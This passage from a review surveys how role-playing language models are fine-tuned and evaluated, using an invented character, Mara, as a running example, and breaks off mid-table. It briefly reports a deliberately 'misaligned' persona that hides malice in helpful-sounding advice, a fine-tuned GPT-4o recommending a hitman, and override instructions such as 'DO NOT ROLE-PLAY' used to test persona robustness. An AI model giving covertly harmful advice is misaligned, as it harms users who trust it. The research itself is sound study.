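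They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger one equalled or beat GPT-4o on their own evaluation and three existing benchmarks. It scored 93.5% on one of these, LifeChoice, a multiple-choice test of the decisions characters make in novels. This score is better evidence about behaviour than a score for tone. But the novels are famous, so a model may have memorised what their characters decided and still be unable to work out what Mara would do.

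### One model for one character

A developer with a single character can train the character into the model's weights and leave the profile out of the prompt. *Character-LLM* came close to this by fine-tuning a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each person and including only a short description of the scene in the prompt. It used separate copies because the researchers found that training on one person's scenes alone kept the characters' knowledge apart and made the acting more accurate.

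Andreasen and Esterle (2026), in *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, fine-tuned models on very little character dialogue for computer games that run on a player's own machine. In their method, a writer composes 10 to 20 questions and answers in the character's voice. The developers train a small model on them with LoRA, use that model to generate more pairs, and check those by hand. For a merchant character, this produced a set of about 115 pairs, and a second round expanded it to about 564. Andreasen and Esterle trained DistilGPT-2, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on each set.

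An LLM judge checked 100 answers from each version for correct facts and for suitable refusals when the merchant wouldn't know the answer. Mistral trained on the small set got 93% right. TinyLlama got 55% with the small set and 39% with the large one, while DistilGPT-2 got 16% and 9%. Both did worse with the large set, probably because it consisted of a model's output and contained more mistakes. Andreasen and Esterle also mention overfitting as a possible cause.

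The merchant's memories stay outside the model. One database holds past conversations with the player, another holds facts about the game world, and the program adds the relevant entries to each prompt. One trained model can therefore play several merchants with different memories but the same personality. Swapping the databases takes less than 0.03 seconds.

The experiment provides little evidence about personality. It tests only facts, recall and grammar, and it doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with one that was given a good persona prompt instead. A model also has far less to learn from twenty examples to play a merchant who knows his prices and declines to discuss computers than it would to play Mara.

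### One model for any profile

A service with thousands of characters needs one model that can follow whichever profile it receives, so the training data should cover many roles. *Crab*, by He and colleagues, uses 41,631 dialogues for 18,424 roles, an average of just over two each. With so few dialogues per role, the model can't lower its loss much by memorising individuals, so it has to use the profile. Each example also describes the scenario, the other speaker and their relationship when that information is available.

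Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 1.94 to 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 3, ahead of GPT-4 at 2.13. The scores came from an automatic judge that He and colleagues built themselves, and each of the four other automatic judges they tried put a different model first. Human raters, who were more independent, ranked 423 replies from the trained model, Crab, and from GPT-3.5 and another role-play model. They put Crab first about 48% of the time, where chance would give 33%. So the training helped, but the evidence that Crab overtook GPT-4 is weak.

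The individual scores are less encouraging for complex traits. Crab improved most in how engaging its replies were (0.52 points), followed by fluency (0.35). It improved less in knowledge of the role (0.20) and character-specific language (0.16). When He and colleagues removed the basic description of the character from training, the overall score fell by only 0.03. Much of what the model learned may have been how to write lively, shorter replies regardless of the character.

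The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* from Kuaishou, which supplied the template for Mara's profile, is the fullest recent account of training such a model. The team started with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took 12 characters from a novel, invented 13 more for the same world, and wrote two versions of each, one for male players and one for female players. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model played ten types of user, with typos and sudden changes of subject. Conversations ran from 5 to 25 turns because the first version of the model, trained only on 15-turn conversations, had deteriorated after about ten turns.

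Before training, a filter deleted every profile item that no reply in the conversation reflected, much as Yu and colleagues had done. The 8B model then went through these stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The team adjusted all the weights. LoRA had picked up the format, the forms of address and the habit of following a profile, but hardly any knowledge of the novel's world.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A reply scored 1 if it had the right format, contained no more than 100 spoken characters of text and did not closely repeat an earlier sentence. Otherwise it scored 0.
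3. **First distillation.** The earlier training had halved the model's score on a test of using software tools. The team therefore went back to the original Qwen3 and used the trained model as its teacher. The original wrote replies, and each token earned the reward log P(token | teacher) − log P(token | student), which discourages words the teacher would not have used.
4. **Second distillation.** The original model rarely produced the names and facts of the novel's world, so the teacher had no chance to reward them. On examples about that world, the student instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 64 likeliest next tokens. Tokens counted for less once a reply had strayed far from anything the teacher would write.

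The table gives the 8B model's results out of 100. The first three columns show averages over five runs for characters from the novel's world. Consistency is the share of a checklist of traits, habits and knowledge limits that the character showed in conversation.

| Stage | Consistency | Variety | Suitable length | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 85.1 | 61.5 | 93.8 | 1.9 |
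| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.9 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 38.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 34.3 |
| First distillation | 90.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Second distillation | 92.1 | 97.4 | 100 | 32.9 |

Nearly all the gain in consistency came from the supervised stage. The later changes are within the spread between runs, which was 1.5 to 2.4 points. This makes sense, since none of the three rewards in the reinforcement learning stage related to who the character was. The team credits the reduced weight on stray replies with restoring world knowledge, but the 8B model scored 32.9 with and without it. The profile filter improved consistency by 1.7 points, which is also within the spread between runs.

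The training also helped some models more than others. On a wider set of characters, the 8B model's consistency rose only from 85.3 to 86.1, while the 4B model's rose from 75.3 to 83.2. Repeating the procedure on the newer Qwen3.5-9B produced no stable improvement. That model already followed characters well, and the team thinks the dialogue from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too old for it to learn much from. The benefit appears to depend on how far the starting model lags behind the one that wrote the examples.

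Other developers reward the acting itself. In *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a larger model score each reply for role-playing quality. They also trained another model to rewrite profiles and scenes so that the role-playing model would do badly on them. As the role-playing model improved, the rewriter moved on to whatever that model still did badly, which the researchers expect to include rarer traits and subtle conflicts. In principle, this could produce the scenes between Mara and Tom that ordinary data lacks.

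On CoSER's benchmark, untrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9 out of 100. CogDual, an earlier method, reached 55.4 with supervised fine-tuning and 57.0 with reinforcement learning, and the rewriting method reached 58.6. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures in the same order were 51.4, 55.5, 56.9 and 59.1. Most of CogDual's gain came from supervised fine-tuning. The rewriting method used only reinforcement learning, so a reward for good acting can produce a larger gain without example replies.

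Preference training can target a character's choices more directly. For example, it can pair Mara's offer to change the tyres with a warm apology and mark the offer as better. *ACTOR* (2026) reports preference training on characters' behaviour arranged in chronological order. The training used no CoSER data, but the overall score on CoSER's open conversations rose, although some individual measures did not improve. This suggests that learning what a character does next can partly carry over to how the character talks.

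### What the examples cannot supply

Most characters have too little dialogue for fine-tuning, even in CoSER, which draws on whole novels. *OSPD* (2026) started with CoSER's 17,966 characters and discarded 3,247 for having fewer than five multi-turn conversations. Removing characters with thin profiles left 8,932, about half the original number. Five conversations may be enough to learn how a character speaks, but they are unlikely to show the character with strangers, with family, under threat and in the wrong. An invented character like Mara has no dialogue until someone writes it, and a writer who produces twenty samples will tend to choose the lines that sound most like her.

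Fine-tuning teaches a character's style more easily than its motives, and the gap widens when there is little dialogue to train on. Every sample shows the style, but motives can be inferred only by comparing samples, and several motives usually fit. Stating the motive in the input, as CoSER sometimes does, helps the model connect it with the reply. But this doesn't show how the character got from the motive to the reply, because dialogue mostly omits the reasoning.

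These gaps can also lead the model to invent facts. Li and colleagues noticed in a preliminary experiment that fine-tuned chatbots made up more facts than prompted ones. *Character-LLM* presents one such example as a success. Asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven recalls that his father beat him for mistakes at the keyboard, which is more vivid than anything the prompted models said. He also says his mother worked as a seamstress to support him in his early years in Vienna, but Beethoven's mother died in Bonn five years before he settled in Vienna. The training had taught the model to recall the past with feeling and in detail, and it did so even when it didn't have the facts.

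Extra training examples can make a character less likely to show knowledge it shouldn't have. The same researchers wrote fewer than a hundred "protective scenes" for each character, in which someone keeps asking about things the character could not know. A Beethoven model trained without these scenes answered a question about sorting a list in Python, while one trained with them said that it didn't understand the request. Such scenes work fairly well for knowledge from outside a character's era, but they can't stop the model from inventing events in the character's life, because a false memory looks just like a true one.

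Characters also change, but a fine-tuned model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Training one *Character-LLM* model took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, after the scenes had been generated and checked. LoRA reduces the computation needed, but someone still has to write the new behaviour. If Mara finally apologises to Tom halfway through a game, a new memory can record the apology, but a model trained on her evasions will keep evading. Andreasen and Esterle leave changing a persona during play to future work. With a model trained to follow any profile, a writer can edit one line of the profile instead of retraining. Changing KuaiRP's fictional world would still require retraining, because the team put that knowledge into the weights.

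## How researchers measure whether a character is convincing

To compare a prompted Mara with a fine-tuned one, researchers need a way to score both. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing models, separates general skill at role-play, such as fluency and willingness to take part, from fidelity to one particular character. A model with strong general skill can still write an excellent scene in which Mara acts out of character.

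### Questionnaires and interviews

The easiest test to run is a personality questionnaire. Researchers give the model its persona prompt and have it rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They average the ratings into scores for the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then compare these scores with the opinions of people who know the character.

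One problem with questionnaires is that many characters wouldn't fill one in. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *InCharacter*, found that some models refused because they were playing uncooperative characters, and had to count the refusals as "neutral". They replaced the questionnaire with an interview, turning each statement into an open question. The model answered each one in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. A second language model, the interviewer, then scored each trait from the answers. The researchers hid the character's name from the interviewer because it might have learned about the character's personality in training.

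The researchers tested 32 well-known characters, including Hermione Granger and James Bond, against personality labels from a website where fans vote. The questionnaire correctly rated a character as high or low on a Big Five trait 63% of the time, and the interview did so 77% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The questionnaire matched a character's whole profile in only 7% of cases, and the interview in 31%.

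A mismatch can occur because the model played the character poorly or because the test measured personality poorly, and these figures don't show which. But both tests used the same characters, so the interview probably brings out more of their personality.

The labels are a bigger problem for complex characters. Wang and colleagues ignored any trait on which 40–60% of voters rated a character high, because the answer was ambiguous. Mara's agreeableness could easily fall in that range, since she is gentle with strangers and hard on her son. The researchers also recruited their own annotators, who agreed fairly well on the Big Five (a kappa of 0.76) but much less on a scale for close relationships (0.47), probably because the original works rarely show enough of those relationships. This kind of test therefore has the weakest basis for judging Mara's relationship with Tom, which is the most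 interesting thing about her.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, tested 200 invented people by putting them in situations. For each person, GPT-4o picked suitable settings from a list of 150 and wrote questions about them. The model being tested received a short persona prompt and answered ten questions under each of five rubrics:

- **Expected action:** whether the character does what such a person would logically do in that setting.
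- **Action justification:** whether the character's reasons for an action fit the persona.
- **Linguistic habits:** whether the vocabulary, tone and style are right.
- **Persona consistency:** whether the character sticks to the profile when someone asks about it directly.
- **Toxicity control:** whether the character stays civil when a question provokes them on a sensitive subject.

Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, scored every answer from 1 to 5. They had a sample answer for each possible score, written for that persona and question. The PersonaScore is the average over both judges and all five rubrics.

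Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51, and GPT-4.1 tied with the much smaller Llama 3 8B at 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at playing a persona. The scores could also be close because the test is too easy to separate good models.

Eight of the models scored lowest on the linguistic habits rubric. Voice could still be the easy part of a character, because the short persona prompt contained no sample dialogue and many of the action questions were easy. One question was what the character would do after running out of water in the desert, where most people would do much the same thing.

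*Beyond Recall* (2026) objects that PersonaGym measures surface presentation, and that a system can keep a persona's voice without anticipating the person's decisions. The expected-action rubric covers decisions, but it rewards the logical one. When Tom complains about a missed birthday, a decent mother would logically apologise, so a judge would have to put Mara's profile ahead of common sense to score her correctly.

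### Acting out a scene

In the test from CoSER, the collection of dialogue from novels, the model receives the circumstances of a scene and acts it out in full, playing the characters over many turns. LLM judges then list specific flaws and rate the severity of each from 1 to 5. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) lists the four categories they judge: anthropomorphism (whether the characters seem human), character fidelity, storyline quality and storyline consistency. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* used the first three to judge newly written scenes, each with three characters and 18 turns.

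Scenes reveal faults that a questionnaire can't. *ACTOR* prints extracts from a scene about the model of a dome. In the version by an untrained Qwen2.5 7B, a character called Tommaso addresses himself by name, and then both characters describe almost the same handshake instead of discussing the design. A model trained on CoSER's dialogue avoids the repetition and includes a question about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon turns to general reassurance. These faults are mostly failures of basic competence. The final score averages all the headings, so a model can raise it by no longer repeating itself, without playing the character any more faithfully.

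Suppose a model playing Mara strongly agrees with the statement "I find it hard to apologise to my family." In an interview, it explains that surgeons fix things and leave the talking to others. Both answers are right, and the model could have taken them almost directly from her profile. Then, in a scene, Tom tells her that he waited up on his tenth birthday, and the model writes, "I'm so sorry, Tom. I should have been there."

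Mara has now done the one thing she told the interviewer she couldn't do. A judge would have to lower the fidelity score for this, but might still rate the scene highly for anthropomorphism and storyline quality, because a mother's apology is human and moving.

LifeChoice, the multiple-choice test of decisions from novels, doesn't need the judge. The model receives the character's biography and the situation, and the correct answer is what the character did in the book. Wang and colleagues report that the larger CoSER model scored 93.5% on this test and 75.8% on InCharacter. The two percentages measure different things, but multiple choice makes the task easier. If "offer to change his tyres" is on the list, the model only has to recognise it as Mara's choice, whereas in a conversation with Tom it has to think of the offer itself. Researchers can also use revealed-preference testing, which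 infers priorities from a long series of choices, or remove the profile just before a decision to see whether the choice changes.

According to a comparison in *ArcANE*, neither InCharacter nor CoSER tests how a character's behaviour changes over the course of a story.

### What characters claim and what they do

Several experiments have found gaps like the one between Mara's interview and her scene. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two personality questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they had each model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, after telling it that some would lose it points. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion and checked whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social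 bias and whether each model's confidence matched its accuracy.

In people, personality traits predict these behaviours to some extent. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance.

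Han and colleagues then used persona prompts to make the models agreeable. They used logistic regression to measure how well each test could detect the prompt. A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the prompt by e^β, where β is the regression coefficient.

| Persona prompt | Test | β across three prompt styles | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
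| Agreeable | Sycophancy task | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-controlled | Self-reported self-control | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-controlled | Card game | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The prompts changed how the models described themselves far more than how they behaved, but the experiment probably overstates this gap. The researchers chose these two tasks because they had produced the most counterintuitive results earlier. Keeping an opinion on a moral dilemma is also compatible with being agreeable. Finally, the prompts used lists of trait words, which give a model much less to act on than a full profile.

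*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour with the Trust Game. A player receives $10 and sends some of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The amount the first player sends is a simple measure of trust.

Two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B first predicted how nine attributes, such as age and openness, would affect trust. They then played a game as 50 personas. For each attribute, the researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with their actual order in the game, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The median correlation was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and 0.49 for the larger Llama. Explaining the game before asking for the predictions didn't help overall, and the medians for Gemma and the smaller Llama fell to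 0.40. The individual correlations are noisy because some attributes have only two or three values, so luck can produce a perfect or reversed order.

Mannekote and colleagues also put beliefs into the persona prompt. When these were the model's own predictions, the correlation between belief and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero in Gemma. When they altered the beliefs, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.40. This is a bad sign for profiles like Mara's, which tell a model to behave in ways it wouldn't have predicted.

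In a separate test, the models predicted their own moves over six rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy. Their errors mostly grew as they predicted further ahead.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, compared characters' survey answers with their behavior in conversation. They gave ordinary American identities to nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each character for its opinion on a topic, such as taxes or Coke versus Pepsi, and how easily it changed its mind. Pairs of characters then discussed the topic, and an LLM judge scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

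Most models' characters showed the broad patterns expected of people. In Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 between characters with identical opinions to 1.90 between those with opposite ones. Five of the nine models passed this test, and seven passed a similar one for open-mindedness. Every model failed the same two of the four more detailed tests, and only one model passed each of the other two. For example, Gemma's pairs who both loved something scored 4.8 for agreement, but pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6. Among pairs with opposite opinions, the most stubborn agreed the most.

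Some of this could be the judge's error, since two people complaining about the same thing can sound as if they are quarrelling. The pass marks were also strict. In the last test, the most stubborn pairs had to agree significantly less than every other group. But a character who says she never changes her mind and then gives way fails in much the same way as a Mara who apologises.

A persona prompt can evidently make a trait recognisable in a character's speech, but the character's decisions match the trait much less reliably. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), three personality psychologists rated prompted characters without knowing which traits the researchers had assigned. Their ratings averaged above 4.5 out of 5 on all five traits. *PsyPlay* (2025) also assesses personality from dialogue, because a character's own test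 answers may not reflect how it talks.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

People can't read every conversation in tests of this size, so most studies use LLM judges and check a sample by hand. For PersonaGym, five people scored 1,500 answers with the same rubrics as the judges. The rank correlation between their overall scores and the judges' averaged 0.75 across three models. On single rubrics, it ranged from 0.40, for persona consistency, to 0.85.

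In one case, the persona was a 22-year-old writer from London describing an artwork. The judges gave three models' answers 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, but the human raters gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. None of the answers used the sophisticated language expected of a writer, and only one used British expressions. The human raters agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.71), so unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

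The interviewer in InCharacter did better. On 100 cases, GPT-4's trait scores were 89% accurate against human labels, with half credit for near misses. The scores were clearly wrong in about 4% of cases, mainly where the character had contradicted itself. Mara will seem to contradict herself more often than a character who is rude to everybody, so the judge may be least reliable on the characters who are hardest to play.

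Judges may also prefer pleasant characters. PersonaGym builds this preference into its toxicity control rubric, which gives a villain a higher score for a mild answer than for a vicious one. Losing one point on that rubric lowers the PersonaScore by 0.2. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* found that immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower than moral ones on PersonaGym, so the rubric could explain a good part of the gap. It can't explain all of the evidence, because immoral characters also did worse on CoSER, which has no such rubric, and human raters showed the same trend.

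A model can please the user without playing the character accurately. Using interviews, InCharacter found that characters on the popular service Character.AI matched their Big Five labels only 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. Wang and colleagues observed that the characters' answers seemed human but tended to be compliant and pleasing. A vivid answer, such as the trained Beethoven's false memory of his mother in Vienna, could also mislead a judge who doesn't check the facts.

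Researchers have several ways to reduce these biases. *PsyAgent* (2026) uses one outside model to grade all the others, so that none grades itself. It also runs the grading with the rubric's items in normal and reversed order to check whether order affects the results, and it acknowledges that the grader's own bias remains. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three judges and adds a fourth model when they disagree too much, although one of the three, Qwen3-32B, also plays all the supporting characters. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) proposes anonymous benchmarks because a famous name can bias the evaluation.

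Samuel and colleagues had four different models judge the same answers and found no significant differences. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but the four may share blind spots, and the London writer example shows that two judges can both be wrong.

Scoring smaller pieces of text can also help. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, argue that a single score for a long reply hides brief lapses, so they score each sentence separately and filter out sentences that carry too little information about personality. Scoring by sentence would catch an "I'm so sorry" in the middle of Mara's dry remarks. But the filter might discard "Have you had the boiler looked at?", which is uninformative about her unless the judge has been told that she owes Tom an apology.

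*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how consistent a line is with the persona prompt and, separately, with other lines, and checks both measures against human annotations. Comparing lines could reveal that Mara apologises on Tuesday but refuses to on Wednesday, though a judge would still need the context to know whether she had a reason to change.

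A program can score LifeChoice, the card game and the Trust Game without a judge's opinion, by comparing the model's choice with an answer key or counting the cards and dollars. Scores on PersonaGym, CoSER and InCharacter all depend on an LLM's judgment, and so the CoSER gains reported for *ACTOR* and other training methods depend on it too. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* also relies on an LLM's judgment for its evidence that preference training widens the gap between moral and immoral characters.

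## Prompting and training compared on the same traits

Few of the training experiments described so far also tested a prompted copy of the same model playing the same character, so it is hard to tell whether training achieved anything a good prompt couldn't. Several groups have made this comparison, mostly with simple traits such as "sarcastic" or "high in openness". Their results suggest that training makes a trait more persistent and often more natural, but only sometimes stronger. Several of the tests were also easier for the trained models than for the prompted ones.

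### Training a persona in as the default

Models like Crab and KuaiRP still need a profile in the prompt. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer in character even when the prompt doesn't mention a character. It was the first open version of character training, which companies such as Anthropic use to shape their assistants.

The researchers invented 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a remorseful one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For each persona they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona. They then trained each persona into three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) in two steps.

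1. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions with no such prompt. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own. The training data left out the system prompt, so the small model learned to answer in character without one.
2. **Introspection.** The distilled model wrote about itself, giving 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as a letter to its earlier self or a Wikipedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts finished the job.

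The core of the DPO loss for one pair of answers is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ).

Here y⁺ is the in-character answer, y⁻ is the small model's default answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β was 0.1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely than it was before training and y⁻ becomes less likely. Every pair uses the default Assistant's reply as the bad example, whereas supervised fine-tuning on dialogue never shows the model that reply.

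The introspection step was meant to add detail that doesn't fit in ten statements. Llama, trained to be nonchalant, wrote a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The step also seems to change habits that distillation doesn't. Asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after distillation, and produced "My thoughts are popcorn" only after introspection.

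Other habits survived both steps. When asked to invite five historical figures to dinner, the original Llama chose Leonardo da Vinci, Frida Kahlo, Albert Einstein, Virginia Woolf and Nelson Mandela. The fully trained remorseful version apologised at length for presuming to choose, then invited da Vinci, Kahlo, Einstein, Marie Curie and Martin Luther King. This example fits Maiya and colleagues' description of their method as changing manner more than content. That is a serious limit for a character like Mara, whose most important trait is something she does.

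### Letting the model pick a trait

Maiya and colleagues inferred a model's preferences from its choices rather than from what it says about itself. In a system prompt, they offered the model two one-word traits, drawn at random from a list of about 150, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and an LLM judge decided which trait it had picked.

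The researchers turned 25,000 of these verdicts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two traits have ratings R₁ and R₂, the model should pick the first with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

so a trait with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time.

Before training, the three models favoured different traits. Qwen leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Llama more often chose a colloquial manner, and Gemma scored high on "excitable" and "anxious". The average rank correlation between the models' scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the three models ended up with much the same persona. Training also lowered the scores of traits opposed to a constitution, although the constitutions describe only the behaviour the researchers wanted.

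This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the model has to act on its choice. But it compares models before and after training and doesn't include a persona-prompted model. It also gives each trait a single score, averaged over a few hundred unrelated requests. Mara's "gentle" score would depend mostly on how many of those requests came from strangers.

### Telling the model to drop the act

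The direct comparison with prompting tested whether instructions could make the models drop their personas. Models answered 500 questions with one of eight instructions added at the end, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from. If the prediction was wrong, the persona had probably disappeared.

Prompted models often went back to the generic assistant. Activation steering maintained personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models kept their personas best on average, and introspection improved on the results of distillation.

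The test shows convincingly that training changed the model's default behavior, which is what the researchers set out to show, but it doesn't compare prompting and training fairly. One of the eight instructions tells the model to ignore any previous stylistic instructions and respond as it normally would. A persona prompt consists of such instructions, so a prompted model that drops the persona has done as it was told. The trained model has no such instructions to ignore, and its normal way of responding is now sarcastic. Another instruction asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, and a model that stays sarcastic after that has failed to follow a reasonable request.

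Whether this resistance is useful depends on the product. In a game with one merchant, the merchant should stay in character even when a player types "stop role-playing". But a service with thousands of characters needs a model that adopts whichever persona the prompt describes. And in any product, the model should break character when a user does so because something is wrong in real life.

A second test came closer to ordinary drift, because nobody told the model to drop its character. The original, untrained model first answered a question in its usual Assistant voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model had to continue from that out-of-character answer. The classifier's success is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of a persona's answers it found with the share of its guesses that were right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 11 personas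 would get about 0.09.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up F1, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up F1, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Judged more coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Introspection clearly helped the models recover from an out-of-character reply. But this test compared only two stages of training, so it doesn't show how well a model with a persona prompt would have recovered. It also covered only one follow-up, whereas the student with ADHD in the drift experiments faded over 28 turns. Training probably slows drift but doesn't stop it. The Assistant is itself a persona that companies trained into their models, and Lu and colleagues saw it slip in therapy-like conversations.

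### Sounding natural

The last two rows of the table come from a judge that read pairs of answers and picked the more coherent one, given the persona. The trained models' lead over prompting is large in Llama and Qwen, but there are two reasons to discount it.

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model whose replies the trained models had learned to imitate, so it may have been biased toward answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging can be circular and recommend human raters.

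The prompt may also have encouraged overacting, because it described the model as having "a deep desire to act on the world" so as to express its core traits. A small model given that description and ten statements about sarcasm will probably be sarcastic in every clause. The researchers noticed that prompted Gemma exaggerated less than the other two models, and the advantage of training nearly disappeared for Gemma (57%, with a standard error of 6 points). An instruction to show restraint might have narrowed the gap in the other models.

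Training does seem to help models play villains. When a user told the misaligned Llama that she had had enough of her husband, it expressed sympathy, then suggested exploring whether there was any real justification for staying married. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a GPT-4o model that turned malicious after fine-tuning recommended a hitman. Llama's subtler answer makes it the more believable villain, though these are single examples from different models.

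Human judges in *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also favoured training on real language. The researchers started from 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to continue a post as someone high or low in that trait would. One post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting."

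These expert models then influenced a larger one as it wrote dialogue. Before a model turns its output into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, z. The researchers added the two models' scores together:

z = z(Llama 3 70B) + 0.5 × z(expert).

The large model kept the conversation sensible while the expert influenced the choice of words. Together they generated ten replies for each of 10,000 social scenes, one for the high end and one for the low end of each trait, for a total of 100,000 short dialogues.

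Two graduate students compared 200 of these replies with ones that Llama 3 70B wrote from a simple trait prompt. They found the expert-guided reply more realistic in 48% of cases, equally realistic in 42% and less realistic in 10%. They agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). The students judged the training data, not the models later trained on it, but their ratings suggest that a model prompted to act like an extravert is less realistic than one that has learned from extraverts.

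### How strongly the trait comes through

*BIG5-CHAT* then compared ways of giving Llama 3 70B a single trait. One prompt named the trait and its level in one line, another gave ten sample replies from the dataset without naming the trait, and a third listed adjectives describing the trait. *BIG5-CHAT* also trained versions of the model with SFT or DPO, where DPO used the reply from the opposite end of the trait as the worse one. The trained models still received a line naming the trait, so the experiment compares a short prompt with a short prompt plus training.

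The table shows average scores on two Big Five questionnaires, the BFI and the longer IPIP-NEO. Both are scored from 1 to 5. The first number in each cell is for models told to be high in a trait, and the second is for models told to be low in it.

| Method | BFI | IPIP-NEO |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| Ten sample replies | 4.1 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 2.3 |
| List of adjectives | 5.0 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
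| SFT | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Training did slightly better than the one-line prompt, but only at the low end. The list of adjectives did as well as training or better. Li and colleagues set that result aside because the lists share many words with the questionnaires, which makes the test circular. The objection is fair, but it leaves the one-line prompt as the main comparison for training, and anyone who cared about a character would write a longer prompt. The scores are also so close to the limits of the scale that they barely distinguish one good method from another.

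The ten sample replies did worst. They show how a person talks, but the model has to infer the trait behind it. Fine-tuning on thousands of such replies worked better, though the trait's name was attached to them.

One test used new scenes instead of questionnaires, and a classifier guessed the speaker's trait from the replies. DPO did best. The classifier had learned from the same Facebook posts as the expert models, so DPO may have trained the model to produce the signals the classifier used. SFT may have had the same advantage, but it only did about as well as prompting.

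In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a stronger prompt, which showed the model examples of all five traits before asking for one. They compared this prompt with steering and with a separate LoRA for each trait, on two small models. A classifier scored how often the trait appeared. The table shows the increase over the unmodified model, where an increase of 1 would mean the trait went from never appearing to always appearing.

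| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompt | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
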